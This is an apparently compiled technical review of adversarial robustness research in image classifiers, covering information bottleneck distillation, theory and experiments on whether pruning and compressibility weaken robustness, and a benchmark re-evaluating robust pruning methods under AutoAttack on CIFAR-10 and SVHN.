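The student in IBD can be smaller than its teacher, although IBD does not prune. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters reached 52.11% under AutoAttack, while its WideResNet-34-10 teacher, with 46 million, reached 53.08%. That was 4.4 points more than the 47.73% the ResNet-18 reached with plain AT. On CIFAR-100, the gain over plain AT was 5.2 points, from 24.01% to 29.21%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, IBD scored 27.74%, compared with 24.82% for a fast version of adversarial training.

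Most of this gain came from the teacher's labels. With feature matching, the student scored 48.35% when trained on ordinary labels and 52.11% when trained on soft labels from a robustly trained teacher. Removing feature matching, which derives from the bottleneck's compression term, lowered the 52.11% only to 51.48%. Soft labels from a teacher without robust training gave 43.79%, worse than ordinary labels. This casts further doubt on the method of Qian and colleagues, whose reference network learned only from clean images.

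#### Two teachers

A July 2026 successor, *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, adds a second teacher trained on clean images to recover clean accuracy. In "double distillation", the clean teacher supplies soft labels for clean images and the robust teacher supplies them for attacked images. In "joint distillation", the student also matches the clean teacher's features. Both methods use a ResNet-18 student. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

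| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 83.40 / 47.76 | 56.21 / 25.48 |
| IBD, one teacher | 83.62 / 51.78 | 58.28 / 29.04 |
| Double distillation | 84.08 / 51.69 | 59.09 / 28.26 |
| Joint distillation | 84.02 / 51.89 | 59.45 / 28.79 |

The second teacher raised clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points and changed robust accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.1 points. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with IBD. The attention weights in IBD appear to be unnecessary. In one setup they became almost equal during training, and removing the attention module raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%.

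The paper also varied the student's size, one of the few tests of how small a bottleneck-trained network can be and still be robust. With one teacher, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.29% with 1 million parameters, 48.82% with 5 million, 51.78% with 11 million and 53.52% with 21 million. The 5-million-parameter student was slightly more robust than the 11-million-parameter network trained with plain AT. One teacher worked better than two for the smallest students, which may lack the capacity to learn from both.

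### How much the bottleneck term adds

When a network already has adversarial training or a robust teacher, a bottleneck term typically adds about one percentage point or less to its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR. Removing the term from HBaR, PwoA or IBD while keeping the rest of the method lowered accuracy by about that amount. A robust teacher contributes far more. Its labels alone raised IBD's accuracy by almost four points, and PwoA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% with the teacher and 0% without it.

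Results from other teams suggest that even one point may be optimistic. Kuang and colleagues measured 49.77% for HBaR and 49.58% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, and 26.62% for HBaR and 25.27% for TRADES on CIFAR-100. In the 2026 dual-teacher paper, both methods scored 49.75% on CIFAR-10. HBaR led TRADES by 0.31 points on CIFAR-100, but plain AT beat both.

Part of HBaR's benefit may come from preventing overfitting late in training. Kuang and colleagues tested each CIFAR-10 network at its best point during training and again at the end. Plain AT fell from 47.73% to 41.58%, TRADES from 49.58% to 47.02%, and HBaR only from 49.77% to 48.64%. HBaR's lead over TRADES grew from 0.2 points at the best point to 1.6 at the end. Wang and colleagues reported results from the last pass through the data, which would favour HBaR if their networks overfitted in the same way. Stopping training earlier would achieve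 much of the same effect without a bottleneck, although on CIFAR-100 HBaR's lead over TRADES was slightly larger at the best point than at the end.

These small gains are similar to those of ANP-VS (VIB), which beat its best unpruned competitor by 0.3 to 1.2 points under PGD. But none of these later methods uses its bottleneck term to choose which neurons to remove, so their results cannot show whether VIBNet's penalty is better than a simpler sparsity penalty for selecting robust neurons.

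## Theory and experiments on whether compression weakens robustness

ANP-VS removes most of a network's units, yet its reported robust accuracy is higher than that of plain adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether this should be possible. Some argue that each removed unit gives an attack one less path, while others argue that compressing a layer into a few strong neurons makes those neurons easier to exploit.

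### The case that removing units helps

As Madaan and colleagues argue, an attack cannot distort a removed feature, but the remaining features could become more sensitive. A better argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, start from the known guarantee that no attack with a budget below m/L can change the label. Here m is the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its closest rival, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that gap near the image. With m = 2 and L = 50, for example, no change below 0.04 per pixel can alter the label, and the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is within that limit.

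For a single layer, the matching quantity is the ℓ∞ operator norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Each row holds the weights leading into one neuron, so the norm is the most that any neuron's input can change when each input to the layer changes by at most 1. The ReLU activation never enlarges a change, so the product of all the layers' norms is an upper limit on how much the network can amplify an attack. Removing a neuron deletes a row from one matrix and a column from the next. Neither deletion can increase a row sum, so pruning cannot raise this limit if the remaining weights stay the same.

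Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for individual weights. If each weight is deleted at random with some probability, the expected Lipschitz constant has an upper bound that falls as that probability rises.

These arguments concern upper limits on sensitivity, and the actual sensitivity can rise even when the limit falls. Suppose a score is 3h₁ − 2h₂ and the two neurons respond identically. When both neurons change by 1, the score changes by 1, but deleting the second neuron raises that change to 3. Pruning can also shrink the margin, and retraining afterwards alters the weights that the theorem holds fixed.

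Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights from normally trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and retrained them. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then dropped. They also trained MNIST networks with a penalty on neuron outputs, which is closer to removing neurons. The second column below gives the share of neurons feeding the last layer that output zero, and the last column gives the average ℓ2 change DeepFool needed.

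| Network | Inactive neurons (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM accuracy (%) | DeepFool change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25 | 98.20 | 28.62 | 1.32 |
| | 75.92 | 98.27 | 39.93 | 1.59 |
| | 95.22 | 97.96 | 20.98 | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26 | 99.11 | 73.88 | 2.78 |
| | 97.54 | 99.19 | 77.29 | 3.17 |
| | 99.64 | 99.10 | 67.41 | 2.08 |

Moderate sparsity improved robustness in both networks, but extreme sparsity reduced it. Clean accuracy barely changed, so measuring it alone would have missed the damage. A published LeNet-5 with 99.07% of its weights removed had the same problem, with an FGSM accuracy of 67.91% compared with 78.87% for the dense original.

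This evidence comes from undefended networks facing older attacks, mainly FGSM, DeepFool and C&W. It also provides little evidence about permanently removing neurons, because a neuron that is inactive for one image can activate for another, or for an attacked version of the same image.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) also links sparse networks to robustness. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarially trained toy models represented fewer features than normally trained ones over a middle range of input sparsity. Dropping features may therefore be one way training achieves robustness, but the effect depends on which features it drops.

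### How a few dominant neurons raise sensitivity

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They call a layer neuron-compressible when a few rows of its weight matrix hold most of the total weight, so that deleting the other rows changes little. They compare layers with the same Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

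Take two layers with four inputs and four neurons:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.3 & 1.3 & 1.3 & 1.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared weights add up to 7.84 in both. An attacker changes every input by 0.03.

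| | A | B | B with only its first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| ℓ∞ operator norm | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Largest change in one neuron | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Total change over all neurons | 0.336 | 0.264 | 0.156 |

Concentrating the weights nearly doubles the largest change, and deleting the weak rows does not undo this. But the total change falls when the weights are concentrated, and falls again after pruning. Madaan and colleagues add up the distortion of all features, so the pruned layer would rank as the safest of the three by their measure. Whether the largest change or the total matters more depends on the next layer. B passes on a smaller change than A if the next layer weights all four neurons equally, but can pass on a larger one if that layer relies on the first neuron, as it must once the others are gone.

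For a general layer, let N be the sum of all row sums, k the number of dominant rows, and t the share of N in the other rows. Let b be the spread, defined so that the weakest dominant row sum is (1 − b) times the largest. The dominant rows add up to (1 − t)N. Their average cannot exceed the largest row sum, and none of them is below (1 − b) times the largest, so

$$\frac{(1-t)N}{k} \;\le\; \|W\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{(1-t)N}{(1-b)\,k}$$

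Barsbey and colleagues then replace N with a limit based on the Frobenius norm:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-t}{1-b} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{hr} + hs}{k} \, \|W\|_F$$

Here h is the layer's width, r is the number of dominant weights in each row, and s measures how much of a row lies outside those weights. The limit rises when fewer rows dominate or when the dominant rows are unequal.

The limit falls when each row has fewer large weights, which helps reconcile this theory with the findings of Guo and colleagues, who removed individual weights. If the first row of B were (2.6, 0, 0, 0), it would contribute the same amount to the Frobenius norm, but its row sum would be 2.6 instead of 5.2. In an experiment on MNIST, an ℓ1 penalty on individual weights compensated for the harm from neuron sparsity, so sparsity within rows and sparsity across rows can have opposite effects.

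For a whole encoder, meaning all layers before the final classifier, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the limits for its layers. They also include correction factors of at most 1, because a change that one layer amplifies does little harm if the next layer hardly responds to it. Call the result L̂. For a classifier with two classes, logistic loss and output weights C,

$$\text{loss under attack} \le \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon \, \hat{L} \, \|C\|_1$$

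where ‖C‖₁ is the sum of the absolute output weights. They tested the ℓ2 version of this formula on small networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied compressibility through the rank of the weight matrices. The predicted gap was about ten times too large, but its correlation with the measured gap was 0.947.

However, a limit on the loss is not a limit on robust accuracy. Halving all the output weights halves the last term, but it also halves every margin and leaves every decision unchanged. Robust accuracy depends on sensitivity relative to the margin, as in the guarantee that Guo and colleagues use, and the theory does not predict how compression affects the margin.

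### What happened when training made networks compressible

Barsbey and colleagues therefore ran a broad set of experiments. Most used group lasso, which penalizes the length of each row and so pushes whole rows toward zero. Their main attack was AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD.

In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, they reset the Frobenius norm of each layer at every training step, so the penalty could change only how the weights were distributed. Robust accuracy fell as the layers became more compressible. For a ResNet-18, they used ordinary weight decay and a version of group lasso that ignores the overall size of the weights. Robust accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell. The ResNet-18 results were similar under the full AutoAttack and under the gradient-free Square Attack alone, so gradient obfuscation is an unlikely explanation. In a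 VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the architecture Madaan and colleagues used, robust accuracy did not rise at first.

They also fine-tuned two pretrained image transformers, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. They used an attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, because larger attacks can push accuracy so close to zero that differences between networks disappear. Accuracies are percentages.

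| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin results are the clearest. The strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 30.1 points, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain the drop in robust accuracy.

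Adversarial training, with attacked images making up half of each batch and a budget of 8/255, made every network more robust, but the more compressible ones still did worse. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-100, froze them, and trained only a new output layer for CIFAR-10. Encoders with more row sparsity produced less robust classifiers.

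Two further experiments examined the mechanism. In the first, which used an MNIST network with a few dominant directions in its weights, the attacks lined up with those directions and changed the hidden representation by a larger proportion. The second used universal adversarial perturbations, each of which fools the network on many images. Increasing the Frobenius norm alone made networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones, while increasing compressibility made them more vulnerable to both. This fits the theory, because a dominant neuron is a weak point for every image.

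### Pruning compressible networks, and two remedies

Most of these experiments tested attacks on compressible networks whose weak rows had not yet been removed. To test pruning itself, Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with the sparsity penalty and one without, and removed growing shares of their filters. The penalized network never matched the clean or robust accuracy that the ordinary one had before pruning. But the ordinary network's accuracy fell quickly as more filters were removed, and at high pruning ratios the penalized network did considerably better.

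The compressibility penalty thus reduces robustness unnecessarily if a device can run the dense network, but when the network has to be small, training it for pruning is better than pruning one that was not trained for it.

Fine-tuning after pruning did not stop robust accuracy from falling much faster than clean accuracy as more filters were removed, even when the fine-tuning included adversarial examples.

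Two remedies based on the theory improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. The first removes filters until each layer has lost the same share of its total weight, rather than the same percentage of its filters, which avoids pruning any one layer too heavily. The second penalizes differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer, to reduce the spread b. Barsbey and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such measures can fully remove the danger, and recommend moderate pruning combined with other methods, such as distillation or storing weights at lower precision.

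They also measured two existing methods for pruning robust networks, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Both produced lower operator norms than simpler pruning baselines, although neither was designed to. Grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training, so adversarial training alone cannot explain the lower norms.

### Moderate and excessive sparsity

*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why sparsity might help robustness at first and hurt it later. The team adversarially trains networks with individual weights removed. They argue that moderate pruning lowers the Lipschitz constant, while heavy pruning raises the condition number κ, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any input. When κ is 50, a 1% change in the input can change the output by up to 50%, and a row of zeros in the matrix makes κ infinite.

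The paper's central theorem, L/(2‖W‖) ≤ κ, does not support its conclusion that shrinking the weights through pruning must eventually push κ up. For a single linear layer, L cannot exceed 2‖W‖, so the left side is at most 1. The condition number κ is never below 1, so the inequality holds at any sparsity. The argument also transfers poorly to the removal of whole neurons. A row of zeros makes κ infinite, but deleting that row can make κ finite again without changing what the network computes.

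Their experiments are more informative. They added a penalty meant to control κ to a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Weights removed | Without the penalty (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.92 | 54.09 |
| 95% | 45.61 | 53.54 |

Raising sparsity from 90% to 95% caused a drop of 4.3 points without the penalty but only 0.6 with it. However, the penalty is the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm, so halving all the weights in a layer reduces the penalty without changing κ. The benefit may therefore come from smaller weights rather than better conditioning.

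The evidence that moderate sparsity beats a dense network is weaker. Feng and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% to 72.76% as their method increased sparsity from zero to 90%, while accuracy fell for two competing methods. But in their main results, the same method reached only 57.63% under PGD with the same architecture, dataset and sparsity. The two tests used different forms of adversarial training, but that is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. The 72.76% figure is also close to the 75.28% that the best model in Bunzel's 2026 collection reached under AutoAttack, so it probably comes from a weaker attack.

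### Whether the result reaches VIB pruning

VIBNet's penalty also concentrates a layer in a few neurons, but Barsbey and colleagues did not test VIBNet. They argue that the vulnerability arises regardless of how a network becomes compressible. If so, VIB pruning would also create it, provided that the surviving neurons dominate in the theory's sense.

A VIBNet gate multiplies a neuron's output by μ, which changes sensitivity as much as multiplying the neuron's row of weights by μ. The penalty depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, so it does not determine how large the rows that remain after pruning become.

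Suppose four neurons compute the same feature and the next layer averages them. If each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the average has a ratio of 20, because the independent noise partly cancels out. The total penalty for the four neurons is 7.17. A single neuron with a ratio of 20 would carry the same signal and noise with a penalty of 3.04, so VIBNet favours merging the four into one. After the merger, the next layer applies a weight of 1 to the remaining neuron instead of weights of ¼ to each of the four. No row sum increases, and the network computes the same function with the same sensitivity to attack.

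However, the Frobenius norm of the first layer has halved. If training then enlarged the remaining neuron's weights until the norm returned to its old value, their row sum would double. Removing redundant neurons is therefore harmless in itself, but becomes dangerous if the weights of the remaining neurons grow.

Pruning could greatly increase a layer's operator norm. On CIFAR-10, ANP-VS with VIB masks kept only 9 of the 512 filters in the tenth layer. If a layer's weights are spread evenly over 512 rows and then evenly over 9, with the same Frobenius norm, the operator norm rises by a factor of √(512/9), or about 7.5. If the nine filters keep their original weights, it does not rise. Madaan and colleagues did not report operator norms, so we don't know where the actual change falls between these two cases.

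Their networks pruned with VIB on clean images provide little evidence on whether compression weakens robustness. These networks had no defence and were attacked at the full budget, so they had little robustness to lose. A fair test would use smaller budgets, as Barsbey and colleagues did, and compare networks trained with different VIB penalties.

### How ANP-VS could still report gains

The results conflict most sharply on CIFAR-10. Madaan and colleagues combined adversarial training with beta-Bernoulli masks, without the VS loss, and gained 5.8 points over plain adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues combined adversarial training with group lasso and lost robust accuracy. Both methods learn which units to keep while training on attacked images. Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results.

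The VS loss contributed little to robustness on CIFAR once the beta-Bernoulli masks were in place, even though it directly discourages the amplification that should weaken robustness in theory. Lower distortion does not explain the effect of the masks either. On CIFAR-10, a dense network with the VS loss and a masked network without it had almost the same vulnerability (0.024 and 0.022), but the masked network was about four points more robust.

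Pretraining explains part of the lead over plain adversarial training, but the beta-Bernoulli version also beat a pretrained dense network.

Overfitting may also matter, because a pruning penalty could slow the loss of robustness late in adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues stopped training based on accuracy or loss on separate validation images, which would remove most of that advantage. Madaan and colleagues trained every network for 200 passes through the data and mention no early stopping, so their dense baselines may have passed their peak robustness.

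Shrinking weights are another possible explanation. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that robust training significantly lowers the Lipschitz constant of MNIST networks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that, in ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which measures how much a small ℓ∞ attack can achieve. This held even for training budgets so small that clean accuracy hardly changed.

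But adversarial training also reduces the sensitivity of dense networks, so lower sensitivity explains the lead of ANP-VS only if its masks reduce sensitivity further. Ordinary group lasso, a sparsity penalty, can do this. In a ResNet-18, it slightly raised robust accuracy at first, which Barsbey and colleagues attribute to smaller weights, before the harm from concentration outweighed this gain. Their main experiments deliberately removed the benefit by fixing the norm or using a penalty that does not depend on scale. ANP-VS has no such restriction. Still, group lasso helped only at very low penalty strengths, whereas ANP-VS gained robustness while removing most of its units.

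Finally, the studies used different attacks. Madaan and colleagues used PGD with a fixed step size, while the declines that Barsbey and colleagues found persisted under AutoAttack. A weak attack also overstates the robustness of dense baselines, so it can make pruned networks wrongly appear more robust than dense ones only if it misses more weaknesses in the pruned networks. This can happen, as with PwoA's smallest LeNet, where PGD missed most of the damage that AutoAttack found.

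## Re-evaluations of adversarially pruned networks under common attacks

Papers on robust pruning usually use different attacks, network sizes and training schedules, so their results are hard to compare. In a 2024 survey and benchmark, revised in 2025, Piras and colleagues classified 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness. They then tested those with working code against AutoAttack at the same network sizes.

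### How the survey classifies methods

The classification covers when each method prunes, what it removes and how it chooses what to remove. Of the 26 methods, 21 can remove single weights and 13 can remove whole structures, such as filters (eight can do both). Eleven methods remove the same share of every layer, while 15 fix only the overall share and let it vary between layers. The simplest approach is to delete the smallest weights, but more methods score each weight or filter by its importance for robustness and delete those with the lowest scores.

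ANP-VS, which is not on the list, would count as a structured method that lets the layers differ.

According to Piras and colleagues, only nine of the 26 methods were originally tested with AutoAttack, although their table marks ten. A few methods are older than AutoAttack. Even the papers that used it often applied it only to a few selected networks and used PGD for the rest.

### Four methods to compare with the bottleneck

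The 2019 ADMM method, a baseline in the ANP-VS experiments, removes the same share of every layer. *HYDRA* compares its own method with ADMM, starting both from the same pretrained networks. HYDRA did better at every pruning ratio, by up to 3.8 points in robust accuracy and 4.7 in clean accuracy. Its pruning step took 20 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ADMM.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains how HYDRA learns its importance scores while the weights stay fixed. The scores start proportional to the weights. Selecting the k highest scores has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats the selection as the identity function. A deleted weight's score therefore still receives updates, and the weight can return. Suppose a layer can keep two of three weights, whose scores are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.48. The third weight is off, but if switching it on would reduce the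 adversarial loss, its score rises, and at 0.51 it replaces the second. After pruning, adversarial training fine-tunes the remaining weights.

HARP (2023) uses the same kind of scores but adds penalty terms to learn how much to remove from each layer. With 90% of a ResNet-50's weights removed, HARP kept 23.35% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 21.36% for HYDRA.

Bayesian connectivity sampling, which Özdenizci and Legenstein proposed in 2021, is the method most similar to ANP-VS. Its loss combines a robust training objective with a prior that favours sparse networks. Together they define a posterior, a probability distribution over possible networks given the data, from which the method samples connections during training. It draws new connections to replace those it removes, so the total stays the same. The beta-Bernoulli version of ANP-VS also learns a distribution over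 what to keep, but it covers whole neurons and filters, and the final network size depends on the penalty strength. Piras and colleagues could not get the code for connectivity sampling to work in their benchmark, so it has no score there.

### Scores under AutoAttack

The benchmark uses ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. It runs AutoAttack on every test image with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ten methods had usable code for removing individual weights, and four of these could also remove filters.

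Of the four, PwoA copies a robust teacher using only clean images, and TwinRep writes each weight as the product of two trainable numbers. This product form shrinks weights much as weight decay does, so deleting the smallest ones does less harm. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for three shares of filters removed.

| Network and filters removed | ADMM | HARP | PwoA | TwinRep |
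|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 50% | 79.27 / 42.68 | 77.38 / 42.73 | 83.44 / 44.79 | 79.90 / 45.58 |
| ResNet-18, 75% | 78.81 / 40.79 | 80.06 / 42.09 | 81.77 / 37.85 | 79.37 / 45.21 |
| ResNet-18, 90% | 70.53 / 37.30 | 77.88 / 41.59 | 76.41 / 28.56 | 78.41 / 44.30 |
| VGG-16, 50% | 74.58 / 39.67 | 76.70 / 40.01 | 66.33 / 30.15 | 77.65 / 43.13 |
| VGG-16, 75% | 70.51 / 37.74 | 73.61 / 39.14 | 63.36 / 24.91 | 77.58 / 42.77 |
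| VGG-16, 90% | 58.58 / 31.79 | 66.45 / 35.62 | 57.71 / 18.39 | 76.26 / 42.14 |

TwinRep was the most robust in every row and lost only about one point between 50% and 90%. HARP lost about as little on ResNet-18 but lost 4.4 points on VGG-16. ADMM lost more than 4.4 points on both networks. PwoA, which its original paper tested only for pruning individual weights, lost the most.

The next table shows robust accuracy after removing individual weights. It includes two more methods, RobustBird and FlyingBird. RobustBird looks for a good subnetwork early in training and then trains it, while FlyingBird removes and regrows connections throughout training.

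| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 95% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 90% | VGG-16, 95% | VGG-16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |
| HYDRA | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 | 30.49 | 26.39 | 15.43 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 | 41.84 | 40.81 | 38.49 |
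| RobustBird | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 | 41.62 | 41.80 | 37.46 |
| FlyingBird | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |

The remaining three methods never exceeded 42%, though Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the original results for two of them. Only HARP and FlyingBird stayed above 40% with 99% of the weights removed. At 90% sparsity, removing single weights preserved more robustness than removing filters for every method except TwinRep.

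The ranking of pruning methods can change with the network, as PwoA's scores show. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, Jian and colleagues removed three quarters of the weights from a WideResNet much larger than the benchmark's VGG-16. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.62 points with PwoA, 6.12 with HYDRA and 13.98 with the ADMM method. On the VGG-16, PwoA scored far below both.

The SVHN results are less dependable, so the benchmark's conclusions rest mainly on CIFAR-10. Several programs did not support SVHN, so Piras and colleagues had to adapt them, and some networks failed to train. The robust accuracy of TwinRep's ResNet-18 rose from 37.33% with half its filters removed to 45.10% with 90% removed, probably because training was unstable. FlyingBird had the clearest result, with a robust accuracy of 49% to 50% on VGG-16 at all three sizes.

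### How far the original claims fell

Piras and colleagues compared the published PGD accuracy of four pruning methods with the AutoAttack accuracy they measured themselves at the same or a similar sparsity. AutoAttack accuracy was lower in all 17 comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points. The drop averaged 4.7 points for pruning single weights and 2.7 for pruning filters. TwinRep had the largest drop, from 49.30% to 42.93% on ResNet-18.

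Not all of this is due to the stronger attack, because the benchmark also retrained every network, which can have a large effect. On ResNet-18 with 90% of the weights removed, HARP scored 45.40% in the benchmark but 49.47% in the *S2AP* experiments, which share a first author with the benchmark and used the same attack and budget. The unpruned networks were almost equally robust (49.48% and 49.36%), so the four-point gap must come from the pruning and fine-tuning. Differences of a few points between methods in the benchmark may have similar causes.

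The ranking also depends on the attack budget. Piras and colleagues ran a second attack that finds the smallest change needed to fool the network on each image, so a single run gives the accuracy at every budget. Of the three methods they plotted, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA at larger budgets.

### What the best methods share

HARP and FlyingBird both adjust how much they remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues think this is why the two methods lead. Pruning every layer at the same rate can leave small layers with very few weights. The first layer of VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights, so removing 99% leaves 17 for its 64 filters, and at least 47 filters lose every weight. A later layer with 2.36 million weights still has about 23,600 after the same cut.

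To test this explanation, they pruned by weight size alone, first at a uniform rate and then with LAMP, a cheap rule that sets a different rate for each layer. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network and rule | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, uniform | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| ResNet-18, LAMP | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |
| VGG-16, uniform | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |
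| VGG-16, LAMP | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |

LAMP gained between 2.4 and 6.9 points. With 90% of VGG-16's weights removed, it beat the far more complicated ADMM method (39.92%). Few of the 26 papers had compared their method with such a simple one.

At 90% sparsity, HARP was ahead of ADMM only because its ResNet-18 was more robust before pruning, scoring 49.48% compared with 44.42% for the network in the ADMM tests. Removing 90% of the weights lowered HARP's score by 4.1 points and ADMM's by only 0.7. At 99% sparsity, HARP lost 4.0 points and ADMM lost 7.2, which is better evidence for HARP's pruning method.

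VIB pruning also removes more from some layers than others, as seen in the uneven layer widths Madaan and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10. ANP-VS therefore shares this feature with the best benchmark methods, without a separate rule for it. It is unknown whether this makes ANP-VS more robust, because nobody has compared it with a version that prunes every layer equally.

### Small robust networks in 2025 and 2026

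*S2AP* addresses unstable weight selection in score-based pruning. When two weights have nearly equal importance scores, a tiny update can reverse their order, so the selection may keep changing during training. At each step, the method shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, computes the update at the shifted scores, and then removes the shift. This favours selections that still work when the scores change a little, but it makes the pruning step 6% to 23% slower.

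Piras, Zhao and colleagues added this step to HARP and HYDRA. It raised the robust accuracy of HARP-pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about one point on average across four sparsities. Much of this gain probably comes from fine-tuning, where they applied the same idea to the weights. Before fine-tuning, the average gain was only 0.3 points, and at 95% sparsity the new selection was slightly worse than the old one.

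They also removed whole channels, which saves computation on ordinary hardware. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network | Reduction in operations | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4-fold | 49.60 | 50.36 | 49.32 | 50.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 15-fold | 48.28 | 48.63 | 38.69 | 39.79 |
| VGG-16 | 4-fold | 47.37 | 48.18 | 47.02 | 47.33 |
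| VGG-16 | 15-fold | 37.38 | 37.17 | 33.15 | 34.53 |

A ResNet-18 with a quarter of its usual operations can therefore be about as robust as the full network, which scored 49.36%. HARP preserves most of that robustness with a fifteenth of the operations. The VGG-16 results are harder to explain, because all four versions with a 4-fold reduction beat the unpruned network's 45.09%. The pruned networks had extra adversarial training during fine-tuning, which may account for some of the difference.

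These scores are modest by current standards. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 collection reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, and an unpruned ResNet-18 trained with information bottleneck distillation reached about 52%.

*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and grows a small network during adversarial training. Each block of a ResNet-18 starts with a quarter of its normal internal width, and at regular intervals the method widens one block by about 15%. It selects the block whose features on attacked images use the most independent directions relative to its internal width. The new channels start with output weights of zero, so adding them does not immediately change the network's predictions. The final network has 21.4% fewer parameters than a standard ResNet-18 but needs about the same number of operations.

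It scored 82.43% on clean images and 56.94% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 51.70% for ordinary adversarial training. Most of the gain came from a stabilizing term in the loss that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. A full-size ResNet-18 trained with the same term reached 56.05%. Growing the network added only 0.9 points, and Ye and colleagues report one figure per method without a measure of spread. They also did not use AutoAttack, so the 56.94% is not comparable with the scores in the table above.

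The same applies to some of the results of Feng and colleagues, who add a penalty meant to control the condition number. Their ResNet-18 with 90% of its individual weights removed had 84.67% clean accuracy and 54.07% accuracy under PGD. They report gains under AutoAttack of up to 8.7 points over the ADMM method.

Other recent claims have even weaker support. *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) removes several kinds of structure at once and reports better robustness after cutting operations by 91%. The gain was only 2.5%, and it was measured under FGSM, a weak attack.

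### Where ANP-VS would stand

ANP-VS and other networks pruned with a VIB appear to have no published AutoAttack results. Piras and colleagues accept new entries to their benchmark from anyone who describes a method and runs their evaluation code on the trained networks. Until someone does this for ANP-VS, its only robustness scores are those from the original paper, which differ from the benchmark's in several ways.

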